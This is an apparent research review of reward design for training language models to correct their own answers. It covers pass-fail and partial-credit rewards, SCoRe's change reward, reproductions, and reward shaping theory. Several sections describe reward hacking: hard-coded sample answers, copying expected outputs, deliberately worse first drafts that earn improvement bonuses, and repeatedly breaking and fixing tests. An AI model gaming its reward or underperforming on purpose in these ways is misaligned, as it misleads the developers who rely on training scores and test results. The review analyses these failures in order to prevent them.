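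Together AI had instead excluded unfinished runs from the updates, for a reason relevant to regressions. An agent may find a correct patch in its first ten steps and then edit unrelated files. If those edits break nothing that the tests cover, the run earns full reward and training reinforces the pointless edits along with the fix. Together AI found that excluding unfinished runs prevented or delayed a collapse, but Song and colleagues saw a collapse when they tried it. They attribute the difference to their starting model, which had already learned from long worked examples, and to their harder mix of tasks.

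### The case for pass-fail scoring

Developers who use pass-fail rewards argue that the reward matches the goal. A program that passes nine tests out of ten hasn't solved a competition problem, and a patch that fixes most of a bug doesn't close the issue. In *NousCoder-14B*, Nous Research justifies an outcome-based reward by pointing out that each of its coding problems has a verifiably correct answer. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, also recommends test results as the main reward wherever tests can be run. It treats sparse feedback as the main difficulty and advises using other signals only to supplement the tests.

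The other argument is that partial credit gives a model more to exploit. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter model, to write one program per programming problem, and rewarded it only if the program passed all the sampled tests within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple edge cases. If the correct output is "NO" in seven of ten tests, a program that always prints "NO" would earn 0.7 from a reward equal to the share of tests passed, but nothing from a pass-fail reward.

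Some results from training with partial credit support this worry. *Agnostics* (2025) reports that models learned to abuse a small partial reward for programs that ran without an error but gave wrong output. *X-Coder* (2026) rewarded a model for the share of tests it passed. An inspection of 700 of the trained model's programs found 60 that contained a trick, mostly hard-coded sample answers. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test, so the tricks added almost nothing to the benchmark score. The inspection covered only the trained model, so it can't establish that partial credit taught the tricks. The benefit of partial credit may also be modest. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards directly and found that partial credit sped up early learning but didn't improve final performance.

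Models can also exploit pass-fail rewards. *RLEF* kept some tests private partly because a model could otherwise copy the expected outputs from its feedback into its next program. Song and colleagues blocked two commands that display a project's history, since an agent might find the official fix there.

An all-or-nothing score also depends heavily on every test being right. *X-Coder* puts the error rate of its test labels at 5.27%. If such errors were independent, about 42% of ten-test suites would contain at least one. On those suites, a correct program would score 0 under a pass-fail reward but typically 0.9 under a reward for the share of tests passed. Luo and colleagues found that flawed or missing tests often produced misleading rewards and made training unstable. They kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests.

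## Rewarding the change between two attempts

Kumar and colleagues developed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to train a model to revise its answers. The reward for the second attempt depends on whether it is correct and on how its correctness changed from the first. They chose this design after two simpler approaches failed: fine-tuning on examples of corrections, and ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns.

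### Fine-tuning on examples of corrections

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each problem from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, twice, and built two training sets from its answers. For the first, which follows an earlier method called STaR, they kept only the pairs of attempts in which a wrong draft led to a correct revision. For the second, Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong answer with a correct answer to the same problem and presented the correct one as the revision. They also made a larger version of each set that included correct drafts followed by correct revisions.

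The table gives the results on 500 test problems. All figures are shares of all problems.

| Fine-tuning data | Drafts right | Revisions right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right drafts added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right drafts added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

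Training only on wrong drafts doesn't always teach a model to change every answer. The original STaR set, like the data from training loops that stop at the first correct answer, contains no correct drafts, and the model trained on it broke more correct answers than before. Pair-SFT also has no correct drafts, but the model trained with it broke far fewer correct answers than before.

Adding correct drafts reduced regressions in both cases, but it also made the models less likely to make changes. STaR's repairs fell by more than half, and the model trained on the larger Pair-SFT set didn't repair or break any answers.

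Pair-SFT had another problem, which Kumar and colleagues call distribution shift. The training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model has to correct its own. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's drafts and worse at correcting drafts it had just written. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model writes new drafts throughout training and is trained to correct those.

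### Why ordinary two-turn training collapsed

Kumar and colleagues next trained the model on two-turn episodes with a pass-fail reward for the second attempt only. They expected the second attempt to improve more than the first, but both improved and the gap between them did not grow. The model also soon changed its answers less often. This outcome, in which a model trained to revise learns to leave its draft almost unchanged, is known as behaviour collapse.

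Rewarding only second-attempt accuracy doesn't stop a model from learning to leave its drafts unchanged. A model that gets 60% of its drafts right and never changes them has a second-attempt accuracy of 60%. So does a model that gets 50% of its drafts right, fixes 30% of the wrong ones and breaks 10% of the right ones. Kumar and colleagues argue that both strategies can look equally good on the training problems, although only the second teaches the model to correct its answers to new problems.

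The starting point also favours collapse, because revision lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4% before training. The model could therefore have gained 11.2 points just by repeating every draft, which is much easier than getting the same reward by recognising which drafts are wrong.

### Stage I: better revisions of the same drafts

SCoRe therefore begins with a stage that prevents the model from earning reward through better drafts. Let r₁ be 1 if the draft is right and 0 otherwise, and let r₂ be the same for the revision. In Stage I, the model maximises the average of

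r₂ − β₂ · KL,

where the KL penalty holds the first attempt near the original model's drafts. The weight β₂ is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. A much weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.01, applies to both attempts.

Repeating its draft would still have been an improvement for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But because training kept the drafts near their original quality, the model could earn more reward only by writing revisions that were better than its drafts. Kumar and colleagues found that Stage I produced a much larger gap between the attempts than ordinary two-turn training did, and that the model kept proposing different answers in its second turn.

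### Stage II: the change reward

Stage II trains both attempts. The draft earns r₁, and the revision earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

The second term is the change reward. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, and their appendix gives α = 10 for both mathematics and code.

| Draft to revision | Pass-fail reward for the revision | With the change reward | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 + α | 11 |
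| Right to right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | −α | −10 |

A regression is now penalized far more than a failure to repair a wrong draft, but the reward for a repair has grown by the same amount. Correcting a wrong answer earns 11 points more than leaving it wrong, and spoiling a right answer earns 11 points less than keeping it. With a pass-fail reward, both differences are 1. The break-even condition for revision is therefore unchanged, and a larger α doesn't make a regression worse relative to a repair.

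The formula equals (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁. By the time the model revises, r₁ is fixed, so the last term acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected update. On average, the change reward therefore affects revisions the same way as multiplying their pass-fail score by 1 + α, or 11. This gives the second attempt more weight relative to the draft's reward and the KL penalty.

Individual updates differ between the change reward and a pass-fail score multiplied by 11. Suppose that in a group of four episodes, the model repeats two right drafts, repeats one wrong draft and repairs another wrong one. With the change reward, RLOO gives the repair an advantage of about 10.3 and each repeated right answer an advantage of −3. With the multiplied pass-fail score, the repair and the two repeated right answers each get about 3.7. These differences average out over many samples, but the change reward concentrates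 the updates on answers that changed, which may help a model learn from a limited number of repairs.

The change reward also explains why Stage I comes first. At the untrained model's rates, revising would earn an average of 0.414 − 10 × 0.112, or about −0.71, while repeating every draft would earn 0.53. The change reward would therefore push a model that breaks more answers than it repairs to stop revising, even more strongly than a pass-fail reward would.

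Kumar and colleagues train each attempt only on its own reward. If the revision's bonus also counted toward the draft's reward, training could encourage the model to write a weaker draft.

### Results on mathematics and code

After both stages of training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% of its drafts and 64.4% of its revisions right on the MATH test problems. Before training, it had repaired 23 answers and broken 79 (15.8% of all problems). After training, it repaired 29 and broke 7 (1.4%). The regression rate q, the share of right drafts that became wrong, fell from about 30% to 2.3%, and the repair rate p rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

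Revision went from losing 11.2 points to gaining 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Breaking fewer correct answers accounts for 14.4 of these points, and fixing more wrong answers accounts for only 1.2. Never revising an answer would have produced 11.2 of the 15.6 points.

How much regressions fell also depends on how badly the untrained model revised with this particular instruction. Kumar and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, a prompting method in which a model criticises its answer before rewriting it. Without any training, right-to-wrong changes fell to 4.2% of problems, but repairs also fell, to 3.2%.

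For code, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval, a similar set of 164 problems. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, a gain of 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 points for the untrained model. Most of the difference came from repairs, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems. Regressions fell from 4.9% to 3.0%, or from eight problems to five.

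Pair-SFT shows why it matters that a model practises on its own drafts. The Pair-SFT model fixed 59.8% of incorrect programs from another model, PaLM 2, close to the SCoRe model's 60.6%. But the Pair-SFT model's accuracy on HumanEval fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

Revision also raised accuracy more than generating the same number of independent solutions. On MATH, taking the most common of 32 independent answers to each problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 drafts and revising each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

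All of these results come from binary rewards, so SCoRe still doesn't penalize a revision for breaking tests if the program is wrong both before and after. In the ten-test example, Revisions A, B and C all earn 0, even though C breaks four tests. Revision D earns 11.

### Beyond two attempts

Kumar and colleagues trained the Gemini models on only two attempts. When they let the mathematics model make up to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

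They also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, on three attempts. They split Stage I in two, first improving the second attempt while holding the draft steady, then improving the third while holding the first two steady. After Stage I, the model solved 16.6% of MATH problems in its draft and 23.2% in its third attempt.

Stage II then raised draft accuracy to 23.0% and third-attempt accuracy to 24.0%. The draft improved much more, so the gain from revision shrank from 6.6 points to 1.0. In this case, the change reward did not preserve most of that gain. The gain was somewhat larger on Functional MATH, a variant of the same problems, where accuracy rose from 23.4% in the draft to 25.6% in the third attempt.

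### How much the change reward contributes

Kumar and colleagues also retrained the mathematics model with parts of the method removed or replaced.

| Version | Drafts right | Revisions right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 points |
| Without the change reward | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 points |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 points |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | 2.2 points |
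| Without fresh drafts from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | 0.2 points |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 points |

The change reward explains only part of the effect. Without it, the model still gained 2.6 points from revision, and its second-attempt accuracy was 1.8 points lower than with it, a difference of nine problems out of 500. Removing Stage I lowered second-attempt accuracy by 3.0 points. Each version has only one reported result, so differences of this size could be partly chance.

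Fresh drafts mattered more, since the gain from revision almost vanished without them. This fits the evidence on distribution shift from Pair-SFT. Training on single answers produced the best drafts, but the model lost 2.4 points when it revised them. Although this model had no practice at revising, its loss was much smaller than the untrained model's 11.2 points.

Another experiment suggests that a change reward can fail to prevent collapse. Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary two-turn training with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, so the draft also received credit for the revision's reward. The model still learned not to revise. Because this run used a smaller α and assigned credit differently, it doesn't show what α = 10 would have done without the other parts of SCoRe.

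### Reproductions on other models

Later researchers have had mixed results with SCoRe, and some of their versions differ considerably from the original. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied SCoRe to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Training collapsed in Stage I, where the KL penalty on the first attempt grew rapidly and the reward fell to zero.

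Cho and colleagues suspected that the penalty was also restricting the revisions. When Qwen's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini. If a model writes almost the same text twice, a penalty that keeps the first attempt from changing will tend to keep the second from changing too, even though the reward pushes the second to change.

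To test this explanation, they first fine-tuned Qwen to write revisions that differed from its drafts, using revisions from Gemini as examples. Stage I then ran without collapsing, even with β₂ at 0.25. Removing the first-attempt penalty also prevented the collapse in the original Qwen model. But Llama-3.2-1B, which left 99% of its wrong answers unchanged, collapsed even without the penalty. Cho and colleagues suggest that the binary reward gave such a weak model too few successes to learn from. Their own method uses partial credit instead.

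Stage I seems to need a model that already makes substantial revisions and sometimes gets them right. Gemini 1.5 Flash revised too freely, and training could make its revisions more selective, whereas the two small models hardly revised.

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, which revises during generation, with SCoRe. They report average scores over ten benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, reading and summarisation.

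| Model | Untrained | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.8 | 70.5 |

These results may be weak evidence about the original method. Han and colleagues list the training data for their SCoRe models as preference pairs, each a better and a worse answer, left over from their experiment with another method. In the original SCoRe, the model writes new drafts and revisions throughout training. When Kumar and colleagues removed the fresh drafts, they lost nearly all the gain from revision. The averages also don't separate repairs from regressions, so the drop for Qwen2.5-7B could come from worse drafts, worse revisions or both.

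Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, followed the original recipe much more closely. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with both stages, binary rewards, fresh drafts and α = 10, and repeated each run three times. In their test, however, the model answered, wrote an argument against its answer, judged that argument and then gave a final answer. During SCoRe's training, it had only received a note that its solution might contain an error.

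Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy improved both before and after the challenge.

| Model | Training | First answer right | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Single answers only | 54.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Single answers only | 37.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 32.9% | 31.5% |

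The Gemma results are the strongest evidence for SCoRe here. The model trained on single answers gave better first answers but lost 13.9 points after the challenge, while the SCoRe model lost only 1.4.

Part of this advantage may exist because each model wrote its own challenges. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave all the models the same first answers and the same outside arguments against them, SCoRe's advantage mostly disappeared. With arguments from Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, the SCoRe version of Gemma reached 52.1% and the untrained version 52.9%.

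Qwen3-8B gave up a right answer on 10.3% of a separate set of 327 questions before training and on 12.2% after SCoRe. The untrained model's rate varied enough between runs that the increase may not be real, but there is no sign of the large fall that Kumar and colleagues saw. One possible reason is that a model can learn to keep a right answer when asked to look again and still be easy to persuade with a wrong argument. Training was also much shorter, at 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with 3,000 for Gemini on mathematics.

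*MM-ReCoder* (2026) provides some independent support for training in two stages. It describes models that write code to reproduce a chart and then revise it. In one version, half of the training samples were single attempts. That model repeated its first output in 63% of cases and improved by an average of 0.05%. In another version, the researchers first trained only the second turn and then both turns together. That model still revised effectively and had the best overall score of the strategies compared. This supports the order of SCoRe's stages but does not test α = 10.

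When reasoning is long, the two attempts may not both fit in the model's context window. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) used SCoRe as a comparison on Qwen3 models and found that SCoRe's rewrites often ran out of space before they were finished, even on easier problems. A correct first attempt can then become a failed answer even if the reasoning contains no mistake.

Newer models may already be better at revising their answers than Gemini 1.5 Flash was before SCoRe training. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found that a second attempt without special training improved accuracy on every benchmark when the results were pooled across models. If a model already fixes more answers than it breaks, SCoRe cannot repeat its largest gain on MATH, which came from stopping Gemini 1.5 Flash from changing nearly a third of its correct first answers to wrong ones.

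## When paying for improvement changes the best strategy

A model rewarded for improving its answer can increase that reward by writing a better revision, or by writing a worse first draft that leaves more room for improvement. Whether a worse draft increases the reward depends on which score the improvement is measured against and which turns receive credit for it.

### Changes that cancel over an episode

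Let v₀ be the starting score and v₁ to v_N the scores after each later turn. Without discounting, the changes add up to

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_N − v_{N−1}) = v_N − v₀.

When the changes in score are summed over a whole episode, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out (a telescoping sum). If a program passes seven tests, then five, then nine, the changes are −2 and +4, which total 2. Going from seven to eight to nine gives changes of +1 and +1, with the same total. A change reward summed this way therefore doesn't penalise a loss that the model later repairs.

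The starting score v₀ affects the best strategy when it is the draft's score, because the model can then increase its total reward by lowering v₀. If v₀ is a fixed number, only the final score matters.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their solution uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. When action a leads from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

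F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the return. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest average return available after taking action a in state s. It equals the average of the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best next action:

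Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same equation for a problem whose reward is R + F, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016) gives this proof in lecture slides on the paper and adds that the identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

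The guarantee requires the discount factor in F to match the one in the return. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a program's score drops from 0.7 to 0.5, then recovers to 0.7. Rewarding the plain difference in score gives it a return of −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.02, while a program that stays at 0.7 gets 0. With the theorem's formula, both programs get −0.133.

Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach a final state that yields no further reward and has zero potential. Limiting the number of turns ensures that refinement episodes end.

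The original theorem covers potentials that depend only on the current state. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states a version for potentials that depend on the whole history of an episode. This version suits refinement because the model's input contains its earlier answers.

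*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. Such a reward isn't always harmful, but it needs its own check.

### Why the final state must have zero potential

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping can change the best policy when an episode stops in one of several possible final states. Adding up the shaping rewards over N steps gives

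shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on anything the model does. The final potential does, because the model's actions determine where the episode ends.

In Grześ's example, an agent can move to one of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts from a potential of zero, so the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent gets more shaped reward by choosing the state with no real reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes the problem. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

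In refinement, this condition can make the shaping reward negative even when a revision improves the program. Suppose the potential is zero before the draft and then equals the share of tests that the latest version passes. If the draft scores 0.7 and two revisions score 0.5 and 0.8, the shaping rewards without discounting are +0.7, −0.2 and −0.5. The last reward is negative because the final potential is 0 instead of 0.8. The rewards add up to zero, as they would for any other sequence of scores.

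Shaping that meets all the conditions therefore has no effect on training when a group-relative method gives each episode a single return. It can help only by moving reward between turns, for instance when training credits each turn separately. *PGPO* (2026) applies this idea to agents that act over many turns. It estimates potentials from the results of the agent's own episodes and uses the differences between these potentials to decide which turns deserve credit. The estimates depend on the sampled group, so the classical guarantee for fixed potentials may not apply.

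*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead sets the starting potential to zero and keeps the final potential. The shaping rewards then add up to a bonus for the quality of the final response's reasoning. By Grześ's equation, this bonus can change which response is best if it outweighs correctness.

### Two attempts that share one return

SCoRe's change reward does not meet these conditions. Its revision earns α(r₂ − r₁) on top of its own score, the draft earns no matching bonus, and the final score keeps its value when the episode ends. If both attempts shared the total reward, each episode would earn

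r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

For α above 1, the draft's score has a negative weight.

| Draft to revision | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Right to right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to wrong | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |

Failing and then fixing the answer earns 1 + α, while being right both times always earns 2. With α = 10, a model that could answer correctly at once would earn more on average by making a mistake on purpose if it could fix the mistake more than 2 times in 11. A model that already knows the answer could probably do so nearly every time.

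The incentive doesn't require a deliberate mistake. With repair rate p and regression rate q, a wrong draft earns (1 + α)p on average, and a right draft earns (1 − α) + (1 + α)(1 − q). The right draft earns more only if

p + q < 2/(1 + α).

For α = 10, the limit is about 0.18. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a p of about 0.10 and a q of about 0.30 on MATH, so a wrong draft would have earned about 1.1 on average and a right one about −1.3. Training on a shared return would have pushed the model towards worse drafts from the start.

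The chart-drawing models in *MM-ReCoder* provide an example of this failure in training. Both turns share the return

R₂ + γR₁ + η · [1 if R₂ > R₁, otherwise 0],

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two versions. Here γ is a weight on the first score, and η is a bonus for any improvement, however small.

| Weight on first score, γ | Improvement bonus, η | First code that runs | First score | Final score | Charts improved by revision |
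|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

*MM-ReCoder* reports that with the bonus alone, the model learned to write extremely poor first versions. The final score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only final answers would have missed the problem. The gain from revision rose from 2.1 points to 17.6, almost entirely because the first versions became worse.

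Giving the first score a weight of 0.5 restored the first versions, but the model then repeated its code in 55.6% of cases and improved hardly any charts. The reward still gave the model some incentive to make the first version worse. With scores between 0 and 1, lowering the first score by 0.05 and then restoring it reduces the reward by 0.025 but adds the bonus of 0.1. The trained model didn't settle on that strategy, so training may not find a strategy even when the reward formula favors it.

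### Crediting each attempt separately

Kumar and colleagues avoid the incentive by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. The second attempt's reward then cannot make a wrong first attempt worth more than a right one.

The draft score is fixed by the second turn, so subtracting it doesn't change which revision is best. This agrees with the theorem, because with a discount factor of 0, −αr₁ is a valid shaping reward with potential αr₁.

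The discount factor is easy to overlook because it appears only in an appendix, while the main formula for Stage II adds the rewards of both attempts. Someone who implemented that sum as a shared return would train a different strategy, even though the reward is the same.

Partial sharing can cause the same problem. If the draft also receives the revision's reward with discount factor γ, its return is

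r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

The draft's score has a negative weight whenever γα is greater than 1. With α = 10, this happens at any discount factor γ above 0.1. In the experiment where Kumar and colleagues used α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the return was 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂. Being right twice earned 1.8 and fixing a wrong draft earned 1.6, so getting the draft wrong on purpose would have lowered the return. In that run, the model learned to leave its drafts unchanged.

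With separate credit, failed drafts all score 0, even though one that sets out its reasoning clearly may be easier to repair than one that doesn't. Baronio and colleagues ran into a similar problem with early versions of GPU kernels.

### Subtracting only part of the draft's score

Cho and colleagues took a different approach in CoCoS, their method for training small models to correct code. Both turns share the return

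γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂ − (1 − γ)r₁,

where each r is the share of tests passed. They call γ a discount factor, but it works differently from the usual one. It determines how much of the draft's score the return gives back after subtracting it. Cho and colleagues tried several values. For answers that pass either every test or none, the returns are as follows.

| γ | Return | Wrong to right | Right to right | Right to wrong | Result of training |
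|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r₂ − r₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | Often lowered the draft's score deliberately |
| 0.5 | r₂ − 0.5r₁ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Chosen for the final method |
| 1 | r₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Closely linked answers, no self-correction |
| 2 | r₂ + r₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 | Unstable |

With γ = 0, a model that is right twice receives no more reward than one that is wrong twice. Cho and colleagues report that the model then often learned to lower its draft's score deliberately. With γ = 1, the return doesn't depend on the draft's score, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. Training was unstable with γ = 2, which they attribute to the difficulty of telling which of the two answers had earned the reward.

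Setting γ to 0.5 still leaves an incentive for a weak draft, because failing and then fixing the program earns 1, while being right twice earns only 0.5. Even so, training did not teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to fail on purpose. On MBPP, the share of its drafts that passed every test rose from 9.0% to 45.0%, though part of that increase may be recovered ability, since the original Qwen model had scored 43.8% with three worked examples in its prompt.

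Cho and colleagues present γ = 0.5 as a balance between the quality of the draft and the improvement in the revision, but they don't explain why the remaining incentive did no visible damage. The following explanations are conjectures.

One is that small models rarely change their drafts enough for a weak one to pay. If a revision is a near-copy of the draft, both have roughly the same score r, and the return is about 0.5r. A better draft then earns more. For fully right or wrong programs, the same calculation as for SCoRe shows that a right draft has the higher average return if

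p + q < γ.

Qwen's results after training imply a repair rate of 0.20 and a regression rate of 0.04, which sum to 0.24, well below 0.5. With γ = 0, a model can meet the condition only if it never changes an outcome, and then right and wrong drafts receive the same reward. The condition therefore fits the results for both values of γ, although it treats programs as either right or wrong, while CoCoS gives partial credit.

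A deliberately broken program would be easier to repair than an ordinary mistake, so a model that learned to write one and then fix it would still earn more total reward. Early in training, however, Qwen repaired only about 1% of its wrong drafts, so trying worse drafts would usually have lowered its total reward.

Another possible explanation is that practice at revision also improves drafts, because the same network writes both. Cho and colleagues trained a comparison model with fixed drafts, so the reward acted only on its revisions. Qwen's draft accuracy still rose to 46.4%, slightly above the CoCoS result. *MM-ReCoder* also reports better first versions after training only the second turn. But Llama-3.2-1B's draft accuracy reached 16.6% in the comparison and 57.2% with CoCoS, so practice at revision can't explain the whole improvement for every model.

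### Measuring the draft's gain from zero

A fixed starting score removes the incentive for a weak draft. Before the model has written anything, its score is zero, so the draft can earn a change reward of r₁ − 0. Adding this to CoCoS's return at γ = 0 gives

(r₁ − 0) + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂.

For SCoRe's rewards on a shared return, the result is

r₁ + αr₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

With α = 10, a right draft and a right final answer earn 12, and fixing a wrong draft earns 11. A right draft now always earns one more point than a wrong one if the final answer is the same.

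The correction also removes the special reward for revising. The first formula is identical to CoCoS's return at γ = 1, a setting at which the model didn't learn to correct itself. In the second formula, α only multiplies the final score. A model that writes a good first draft and never changes it can again earn as much as one that revises.

Potential-based shaping has the same limitation. If never revising was among the best strategies under the original reward, the theorem guarantees that it still is under the shaped reward. A reward that makes this strategy worse must change the ranking of policies, so its designer has to check which other policies have moved up. Separate credit offers a way around this trade-off by emphasising the revision without including the revision bonus in the draft's return.

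Abbasloo and Cheng's own training method also limits the incentive. The model argues against its own answer, as in their test of SCoRe, and all the answering turns share one return. A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer earns 1 and a correct judgment of the argument earns 0.4. If both the first answer and the argument's answer were wrong, a right final answer earns 2, because the model has to find it without help.

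With Abbasloo and Cheng's weights, a deliberate mistake in the first answer can at best tie with being right throughout, although they call the reward for correcting a flawed first answer "an obvious exploit". A model that is right throughout receives 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. One that starts wrong receives 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 if it recovers without help, and 1.4 if it recovers by accepting a correct argument. Any risk of not recovering makes the deliberate mistake the worse strategy. They report that training achieved its gains without lowering first-answer accuracy.

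### Breaking tests and fixing them again

The changes cancel only if gains and losses have equal weights. Suppose each newly passing test earns w₊ and each newly failing one costs w₋. Let L be the number of losses over the episode, counting every time a passing test breaks. The total is

w₊(v_N − v₀) + (w₊ − w₋)L,

where v is now the number of tests passed. If a gain earns more than a loss costs, breaking a test and fixing it again makes a profit of w₊ − w₋.

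Suppose the reward adds 1 for each test that starts passing and subtracts 0.5 for each test that stops passing. A model that takes a program directly from seven passing tests to ten earns 3. If it first breaks two tests and then reaches ten, it gains 5 and loses 1, for a total of 4. It could earn more by repeating the cycle until it runs out of turns. If the episode normally ends as soon as every test passes, the reward also gives the model a reason to avoid finishing.

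Randløv and Alstrøm encountered a famous case of this in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. A step forward and a step back then total 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the step back also has an extra penalty of 3, the two steps total −2. Ng and colleagues traced several such failures to extra rewards that were not differences in potential.

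In refinement, a reward written as a difference in potential can still change the best strategy. The state includes the history of the episode, so a designer could define the potential as the sum of all bonuses earned so far. Any bonus is then a difference in potential, including one that rewards breaking tests and then fixing them. Only requiring the final potential to be zero rules out such a bonus, because the last turn would have to take back all the bonuses.

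Giving later changes more weight than earlier ones also creates profitable cycles. CoCoS's general formula does this, although Cho and colleagues trained with only two turns. For three turns and γ = 0.5, it becomes

0.25r₁ + 0.5(r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂).

A model that is right in all three turns earns 0.25. One that breaks its correct program in the second turn and repairs it in the third earns 0.75, because the repair counts twice as much as the break. Ordinary discounting has the opposite effect, since the repair comes later and counts for less.

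Another option is to reward each test only the first time it passes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, notes that one-time bonuses can't build up through repetition but can still change which course of action is best. A model revising its code could pass tests one to five with one program and six to ten with another, collecting all ten bonuses without ever writing a program that passes every test.

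Weighting losses more heavily than gains prevents a model from gaining reward by repeatedly breaking and fixing the same work, and it favours careful revisions. In the earlier ten-test example, Revision A fixed one test, and Revision B fixed three but broke two. With equal weights, both earn a reward of 1. If each broken test subtracts 2, A still earns 1 but B earns −1.

The same weights discourage useful rewrites that temporarily break something. Suppose a program passes seven of ten tests, and a model restructures it so that it passes four after the first revision and all ten after the second. With these weights, the three losses cancel the six gains, so the total reward is zero. A small fix that makes one more test pass, followed by no further changes, earns 1, even though the program still fails two tests. A separate reward of more than 1 for passing every test would make the rewrite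 the better choice if the model was certain to finish it.

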